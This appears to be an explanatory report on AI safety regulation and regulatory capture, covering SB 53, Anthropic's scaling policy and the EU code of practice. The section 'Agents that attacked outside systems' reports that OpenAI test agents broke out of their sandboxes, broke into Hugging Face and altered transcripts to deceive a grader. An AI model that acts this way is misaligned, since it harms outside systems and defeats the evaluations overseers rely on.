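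An outside evaluator can still embarrass a company it has worked with. Shortly before the AP report appeared, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked American and Australian government websites. A government evaluator may not be independent either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

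### Safety techniques as an argument against oversight

Testing can also provide a reason not to regulate. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, start from a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Tim Wu about how technology can reduce a law's burden on the people it binds. Wu distinguished avoidance, which means designing a product so that a law doesn't apply to it or officials struggle to detect a breach, from changing the law itself, mainly by lobbying. The makers of file-sharing software tried avoidance with copyright law. Yew and Judge add that a company can also use technology to change the law.

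Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to use encrypted information to match people's online activity with their purchases in shops. A company can argue that privacy law does not cover such data because nobody can identify a person from it, even though the company learns what it wanted to know about its advertising.

In discussing changes to the law, Yew and Judge cover evaluations, the release of open models and techniques for making models behave as intended. A company picks the tests, danger levels and protections in its safety framework, and officials may come to think of oversight in those terms. Yew and Judge call this "backburning", after the practice of fighting an uncontrolled fire with a controlled one.

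Proponents of this view quote Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, where he wrote that the immaturity of AI evaluations "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent". Yet Anthropic's own safety framework describes evaluations as providing "strong evidence" of what a model can do. The two positions are compatible if a test is good enough for a company that can revise it next month and too crude to write into a statute. But that is an argument for a regulator that can update its rules, not for leaving the tests to the companies.

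Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail or that companies misdescribe them. Encryption, for example, protects messages even when it also keeps data out of a regulator's reach. Their examples show companies citing safety and privacy work when they ask for lighter rules, but do not show that a legislature wrote a weaker law as a result.

### A mild federal law in exchange for state laws

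In May 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) reports that the proposal failed after Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support because Congress had not yet passed national protections. Her objection gave anyone who still wanted to override state law a reason to offer a federal standard in return.

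MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, compares such offers to the methods of the tobacco industry and the gun lobby, in which an industry complains that a patchwork of state laws creates uncertainty, then makes sure that the federal substitute does little. She was writing about a White House plan of March 2026 that urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bargain even more favourable to the companies, which cited competition with rival countries to seek relief from regulation and offered voluntary cooperation in return.

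Pre-emption is harmful only when the federal law is weaker than the state law it overrides. Critics say this would happen under Anthropic's draft federal bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". He cites nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents in his statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nobody can run a commercial reactor or sell a new high-risk device in the United States without federal approval. The precedents therefore support overriding state law only if Congress replaces it with something similarly strong.

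### When a weak rule could lead to a stronger one

Defenders of modest laws reply that a weak rule may be all that can pass, and that it may produce the evidence for a stronger one. Cimino comes close to the first point when he says that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about any bill that does not limit regulation at either state or federal level. Some history supports the defenders. California's governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047. The railway commission that Olney expected to be harmless gained the power to set maximum rates in 1906, nineteen years after Congress created it.

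The reply holds only if the stronger rule was out of reach for reasons other than opposition from the companies that now call the weak one realistic. SB 1047 is a poor example because the industry helped defeat it. Defenders have a better example in federal politics, where President Trump has rejected new AI regulation and called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax". Anthropic is hardly responsible for his position. But his hostility also lets a company call for regulation at little risk, since it does not expect to get it.

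People outside the company must also be able to use the information it discloses under the weak rule. Reports of specific incidents to officials could help outsiders argue for stricter rules. Outsiders would probably learn much less from a published general safety policy, because the company decides what goes in it. Legislators then need the freedom to act on what they learn. A federal law that forbids stricter state rules would take that freedom away from every state legislature.

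The weak rule must not make things worse in the meantime. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards that apply only to the specialists can reduce safety, for instance because the creator might do less itself if it expects the specialists to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both produce more safety and better performance than regulating neither or only one. This is a problem for proposals to regulate only individual uses of AI, which Wei and colleagues report that companies have promoted. It is not an objection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply to the companies that train the models.

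Finally, public pressure has to last beyond the first law. If Kokotajlo is right that the companies' proposals use up the political will for regulation, the weak law could pass just as the chance of a strong one disappears. Even if the pressure lasted, strong rules that came after a delay like the railway commission's would be of little use to someone who believes, as he does, that AI is advancing faster than companies can control it.

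## The case that company support reflects real risks

Defenders say the companies ask for safety rules because they know they are building something dangerous. If so, they should ask for more as evidence of danger accumulates. Anthropic is the main example, because Amodei has explained at length why he now asks for more than he used to.

### From disclosure to blocking powers

According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic expected in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or cause serious harm by acting on its own, but nobody yet knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real problem. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, so that legislators could later use the disclosures to write stricter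 and better-aimed rules.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He said Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity and put banks and critical infrastructure at risk. He now compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes. Government or authorised private testers would check models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

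The proposal would have covered few companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would have applied only to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) still predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

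A company trying to prevent strong rules would have little reason to suggest that officials be able to stop its products. That counts against the corrosive-capture argument, although the suggestion places no burden on Anthropic unless Congress acts on it. Amodei also makes the progression from disclosure to testing sound more orderly than it was. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that he recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate in 2023, so the disclosure laws were less than he had first asked for. Amodei says that disclosure wasn't enough but had seemed like all that was possible, though his critics could say that it was also all the company was willing to fight for.

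His concern about AI risk at least predates his financial interest in it. He was working on the subject in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he means what he says, though he could still be wrong.

### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for a law resting on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is hostile commentary but includes a detailed summary of them:

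1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models and audit companies. Officials could block training and internal use as well as sales.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
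5. An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability. It could block a model that reached a level without meeting them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as also writing that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. The second point answers Erickson, who had treated Amodei's silence about liability in September as a sign of what he wanted. Amodei's position also differs from the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which reporters obtained in October and which would have overridden some state rules.

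Amodei says Anthropic has already begun to follow the principles on its own. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from text) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company attributes the delay to the need for better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) rather than to any incident. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei admits they will recover some of the lost time.

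Outsiders can confirm little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The best support is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, in which the company said it had delayed pretraining a new model by "more than a month". Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so some delay probably happened.

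METR, a non-profit evaluator, has given some support to the reasoning behind the waiting period. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check the finding.

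The voluntary steps are better evidence of sincerity if the company gave something up to take them. In an exchange covered in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions that he said were sacrifices of this kind, including the refusal to sell to companies based in China and the delayed release of Mythos. He has said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions that point the other way, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices were real sacrifices but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

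thezvi fears catastrophe more than Amodei does and has a different complaint about the five principles. The major companies already test their models before release, and a law that requires tests may not specify what counts as failing one.

### Why two companies might both want a rule

A company can want a safety law out of self-interest. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a model thoroughly before release. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its own losses from accidents.

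| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

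A promise to test won't solve the problem because each company gains by breaking it. A law can solve it if the penalty for skipping tests is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival tests gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping, and a company whose rival skips gets 1 by testing and 0.5 by skipping. Both companies therefore test, neither incurs the penalty, and each is better off by 1 than it was without the law. The whole gain comes from binding the other company, and the example has no third company for them to exclude.

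In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He added, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, that regulation also covers companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Much depends on whether the reward for skipping tests while a rival tests is really 4. Sacks thinks that customers already punish companies whose models behave unpredictably, and that a damaging cyberattack would expose the developer to enormous lawsuits. If those pressures cut the reward to 2.5, a company whose rival tests would want to test too. Both companies could still skip, and get 2 each, if each expected the other to skip, but a credible public commitment to test might be enough to change that.

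Amodei partly agrees with Sacks here. His "Race to the Top" is the idea that recruits and customers reward responsible companies, so rivals copy them. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. The better this works, the less need there is for a law. Amodei thinks it works only up to a point, and writes that the competitive pressure to be less responsible is also "very real".

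Companies also make these decisions repeatedly. Suppose each would respond to a rival's skipping testing by skipping it from then on. A company that skips first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cooperation can then last without a law if companies value each round at least half as much as the one before. Each would also need to see whether the other was really testing, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. Even then, a third developer that refused to join could undercut them both.

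### The same numbers describe a cartel

The table works just as well if "tests" becomes "keeps prices high" and "skips testing" becomes "undercuts its rival". Each company would like to undercut the other, but both do better if neither can, so both would welcome a law against discounts. American airlines had something close to such a law under the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares as well as routes.

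Sacks made the cartel objection the day after Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, which called Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" and told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". If they didn't slow down, he wrote, everyone would know that this was another attempt at regulatory capture.

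Sacks is right that a company which believes its next model could cause a catastrophe should hold it back whatever its rivals do. Anthropic accepted at least part of this when it delayed a training run. But a company that slows down alone is in the same position as the company in the table that tests alone, and Sacks offers it only goodwill. His challenge also leaves companies no way to make an honest case for a law, because slowing down would count as proof that they didn't need one, and carrying on would count as proof that they were never sincere.

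In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would be helpful "for antitrust reasons" for the government to mediate discussions about pace, and that it would have to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off all his "alarm bells". Regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies coordinate. By October the request looked less narrow, as *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" to cover a coordinated slowdown.

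Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake, and it doesn't have to, since people can form a cartel for reasons they sincerely believe in.

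In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society had defended the rule by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court refused to let an industry decide that competition itself was the danger. Nearly all the antitrust experts asked about a coordinated slowdown for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

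The best way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is by what the companies agree on. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that companies can probably share information about attacks, weaknesses and incidents, or test models together, under existing law. They come much closer to a cartel if they agree on how much to invest, when to release products or how quickly to improve them. By that standard, Amodei's plan to coordinate the pace of development was legally risky, however good his reasons were.

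A second distinction is who makes the decision. In Amodei's November proposal, Congress would create the waiting period and an agency could extend it, so rivals would not have to agree on a speed among themselves. This deals with much of the antitrust problem but not with Stigler's, because a government can enforce a cartel far better than its members can. Antitrust law offers little protection against that, because the Supreme Court has since 1961 allowed companies to lobby together for laws that hurt their competitors.

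### The third company and the public

The two-company example leaves out small companies, which are the most likely to object. Suppose a small third company makes a profit of 1 and the tests would cost it 2. It closes, and the two large companies get their 3 each and perhaps its customers. The tests give them a barrier to entry even if they never wanted the small company to close.

Amodei denies any such intention. Hot Air quotes him as saying that the rules he has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". His June proposal would have exempted small companies, but it would have covered a company spending a billion dollars a year to catch up with Anthropic, even one with no revenue. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the September plan on behalf of companies that would have to follow the resulting rules. He wrote that the rules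 for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies".

The example also leaves out the public. Suppose everyone else faces an expected loss of 10 from accidents and misuse when both companies skip testing, and testing reduces that loss to 2. The law then saves the public 8, minus whatever it adds to prices. In the price-fixing version, the companies receive the same payoffs, but the public just pays more. The companies' support for a rule therefore can't show whether it protects the public or only raises prices. Telling the difference requires evidence about the danger that doesn't depend on the companies' opinion.

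### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, or isolated test environments, but they communicated through a software repository that the sandboxes shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, to look for some of the answers. They then altered their transcripts to deceive the automated grader. Amodei and The American Conservative, which opposes his proposals, give much the same account of the incident.

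Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaves no better could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has a stake in how people receive this forecast, and the July incident did little economic harm. But Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents also broke into the government websites that Transluce identified.

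Critics blame the companies' carelessness. Akhil Verghese, who founded the software company Krazimo, told Townhall that the agents "did exactly what they were told to do" and were inadequately contained. Abhi Kumar, co-founder of Voice AI, said the same event could be called an escape or a badly built sandbox. Townhall adds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled key restrictions, and that its engineers reportedly saw what was happening and let the test continue.

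Anthropic gave the same explanation for its own incidents in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. According to thezvi, the letter described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the company's model had the wrong goals. That account is hard to reconcile with presenting the same events in another document as a warning to the whole industry.

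The critics' explanation weakens the claim that AI systems have begun to rebel, but it weakens the case for regulation much less, because an outside organisation suffers the same break-in whether a disobedient agent or a negligent engineer caused it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise considers the safety problems real under either explanation. OpenAI had not released the model, so a law that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack. Amodei's first two principles would cover training and internal use, where the failure occurred.

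Townhall replies that existing laws on negligence, cybersecurity and product liability can deal with many of these problems. That is reasonable when the victim is known and the damage is modest, but less convincing for a disaster that costs more than the responsible company could pay. The incidents are good evidence for Amodei's proposals for stricter containment and mandatory incident reports, but they provide little evidence on his proposal that companies wait 60 days before using one model to improve the next.

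Some of the concern about self-improvement comes from people who would be happy to see Anthropic fail. China's official AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, according to a passage reproduced by Hot Air. Yet China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials are very unlikely to be repeating the warning to help an American company sell its products, though their agreement that the risk exists does not show that it is imminent.

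### When the accusation serves the accuser

Some defenders argue that companies denounce rules they oppose as regulatory capture so that the public's distrust of big business will help defeat them. They call this tactic reverse regulatory capture. It could work especially well on people who would normally favour regulation, and it takes little effort, since an accuser only has to point out that a large company supports the rule.

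A developer that would have to pay for tests benefits when a testing law fails, whether or not the law would have kept competitors out of the market. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Cohere plausibly have an interest in such laws failing, and opponents of AI rules have spent heavily on elections.

The argument relies on motive, like the accusations it is meant to answer, so it is mainly a reason to be equally suspicious of both sides.

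It also does not explain critics with no obvious stake in the industry. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led federal antitrust enforcement under President Biden and were unpopular with large technology companies, rejected the case for an exemption. Kanter said that companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, as Mondaq reports, and that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Someone can object to private coordination in this way and still want strict public rules. One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed any exemption but called for regulation before release, because the major developers had "already proven" that their incentives would not keep the public safe.

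## How company safety policies became legal duties

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Each company decides which test results count as dangerous and what to do about them, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The European Union also based its rules on company frameworks but gave a regulator more say over them.

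This isn't enough to prove capture. Legislators may copy what an industry already does because it exists and seems to work, or because the industry influences them. The history of the documents helps distinguish between these explanations.

### From promises to a statute

In the White House commitments of July 2023, the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release for dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did not define a dangerous result or say what they would do if they found one.

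Anthropic tried to fill that gap two months later with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to be able to protect it from thieves such as criminal gangs. Before Anthropic released it, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic would pause if the protections weren't ready.

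Under the policy, Anthropic would also test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for improvements in method). It aimed to set its alarm at about a sixth of the level where it expected real danger. If the danger lay at 60 units, the alarm would go off at 10. A model that didn't trigger it at 9 units would be tested again by 36, well before reaching 60. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not predict this margin with confidence, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026).

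The idea came from outside Anthropic, which credited the Alignment Research Center in a statement for Britain's AI summit that autumn. The center was a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. It was independent of Anthropic, but its founder, Paul Christiano, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. The British government was soon promoting "responsible capability scaling" too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed its support. By then a small circle of researchers, companies and officials shared the idea, so it is hard to credit or blame any one of them for the laws that followed.

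At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. They agreed to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. No government could enforce the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and describe them as a foundation for the European and American rules.

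California reached the same model after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He then asked a group of academics and other experts for a policy on frontier models, and they reported in June 2025. In an analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

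| Document | Risks to test for | Who sets the danger level | Who tests | What follows a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Misuse, harm to society and threats to national security | Nobody | The company and outside experts | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse and autonomous replication | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside experts | Anthropic pauses unless its protections are ready |
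| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks that the company identifies | The company, with advice from governments where appropriate | The company, with outsiders where appropriate | The company reduces the risk or, in the extreme, stops |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Four listed risks, plus others the company identifies | The company, under review by the EU's AI Office | The company and independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
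| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Catastrophic risks defined in the statute | The company | The company, and outsiders if it chooses | Whatever the company's framework provides |

California's legislators left out the promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy and the Seoul text, but they asked companies to consider much smaller disasters than Anthropic had. Anthropic's first policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, if they arise from one of several listed causes.

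### A standard the company writes

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any important change and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish the results of the risk assessment it carried out under its own framework. It must disclose the role of any third-party evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A company that already includes this information in a system card, the technical document many developers publish with a model, does not need to write anything more. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies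 already followed.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but private citizens cannot sue to enforce the other duties. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, so $1 million was about 75 minutes of revenue. A company could commit several violations at once, and might fear the publicity more than the fine, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying an important model.

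Anthropic's record under its voluntary policy shows how easily a company can adjust a standard to fit its conduct. It had promised to run certain tests every three months, finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months. It explained, plausibly, that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 protections, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. SB 53 would allow a company to make either change if it published its reasons.

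Holding companies to standards they wrote themselves also rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises to stop training if a model fails a certain test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both see a failed test and keep training, only the first has clearly broken the law. A cautious lawyer would advise that company to make its next framework vaguer.

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. To enforce the law in such a case, the state would have to interpret language that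 the company wrote and can change.

Safety tests can become outdated within a few years, which is a good argument for letting companies revise their own, though a law could give that power to someone else. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe. A list of tests fixed by statute in 2023 would have been nearly useless three years later.

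### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It put its legal duties in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Anthropic claimed the law ensured that companies could not "quietly" abandon their safety commitments as competition intensified.

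On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy. Until then it had presented the policy, in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. A lightly edited version from April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

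- Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All its competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision.

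Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the protections it expected to need were more than any single company could provide. It argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers continued. This is the two-company problem from the defenders' case, but Anthropic was now using it to explain why it would not promise to stop alone.

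The old pledge was weaker than many people had thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and Williams and Freund point out that the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a danger level without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

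SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic abandoned its pledge, but the law gave the state no way to stop the change. Anthropic had made the pledge in a voluntary document. If the pledge had been in its compliance framework, the company would have had to publish the new version and explain it, which it did anyway. The state could have acted only if Anthropic had kept the pledge in that framework while ignoring it, or had misled the public about its compliance. Anthropic's claim in December was accurate because the company abandoned the pledge openly.

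The law does protect some commitments that a company could drop from a voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with a reference to cyber operations. The compliance framework Anthropic published in December covers all three. Anthropic could not easily drop them from that framework, because the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk includes such weapons and some cyberattacks.

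A law could stop a company from withdrawing a pledge to pause only if it contained the pledge and gave someone else the power to decide when the pledge applied. Anthropic's new policy moves towards the second condition by recommending that third parties judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that the company was lobbying for less than this reasoning implied. Amodei's June proposal to give government the power to block releases partly answered their criticism.

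### How Europe negotiated its code

Companies and governments fought over how much of the EU AI Act should apply to general-purpose models. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the bill. In a paper it sent them in 2022, the company argued that GPT-3, then its leading language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk and included some changes OpenAI had requested.

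OpenAI was more enthusiastic about regulation in Washington than in Europe. Eight days after Altman proposed licences to the US Senate, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. This episode fits corrosive capture better than a plan to burden rivals, because OpenAI was trying to lighten a binding law that was close to passing while proposing a stricter one that Congress had barely begun to consider. However, a company could sincerely support one form of regulation and oppose another.

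Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, lobbied against binding rules on the models themselves and wanted the law to focus on how people used them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and had a stake in it. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act imposed duties on these developers, with heavier ones for models above the compute threshold, but left much of the detail to a code of practice.

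The entry-barrier argument predicts that a challenger like Mistral will fight rules that its larger rivals want. Mistral fought the rules, but so did OpenAI, one of those rivals. Mistral also had influence through the French government, which wanted a French competitor to the American companies.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code rather than letting the companies draft it. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had warned publicly about catastrophic risks. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared in July 2025, about two months late.

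The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every company would have to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The third made that risk optional and kept four as compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code required companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but largely let them judge whether they had found any.

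Independent testing is still required unless a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched for a qualified evaluator in good time and could not appoint one. The second exception is understandable while few qualified evaluators exist, but it gives companies little reason to help create more.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl complained that model providers had received privileged access. The providers had attended special workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had much less contact, and in the large meetings they could often do little more than submit questions online and vote for other people's. The groups also objected that one of the consultancies helping the Commission run the process had commercial ties to Microsoft.

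The companies' special status came partly from the Act itself. It lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, invite model providers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society groups and others "may support the process". The complaint is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show how much the workshops changed the text. The chairs may have dropped discrimination from the compulsory list because companies objected, or because they thought other European laws already dealt with it.

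Signing the code was voluntary, and the Commission needed the large developers to join, so each of them also had some power to demand changes by threatening to stay out.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Mistral, which had lobbied for self-regulation less than two years earlier, was among the first to announce that it would sign.

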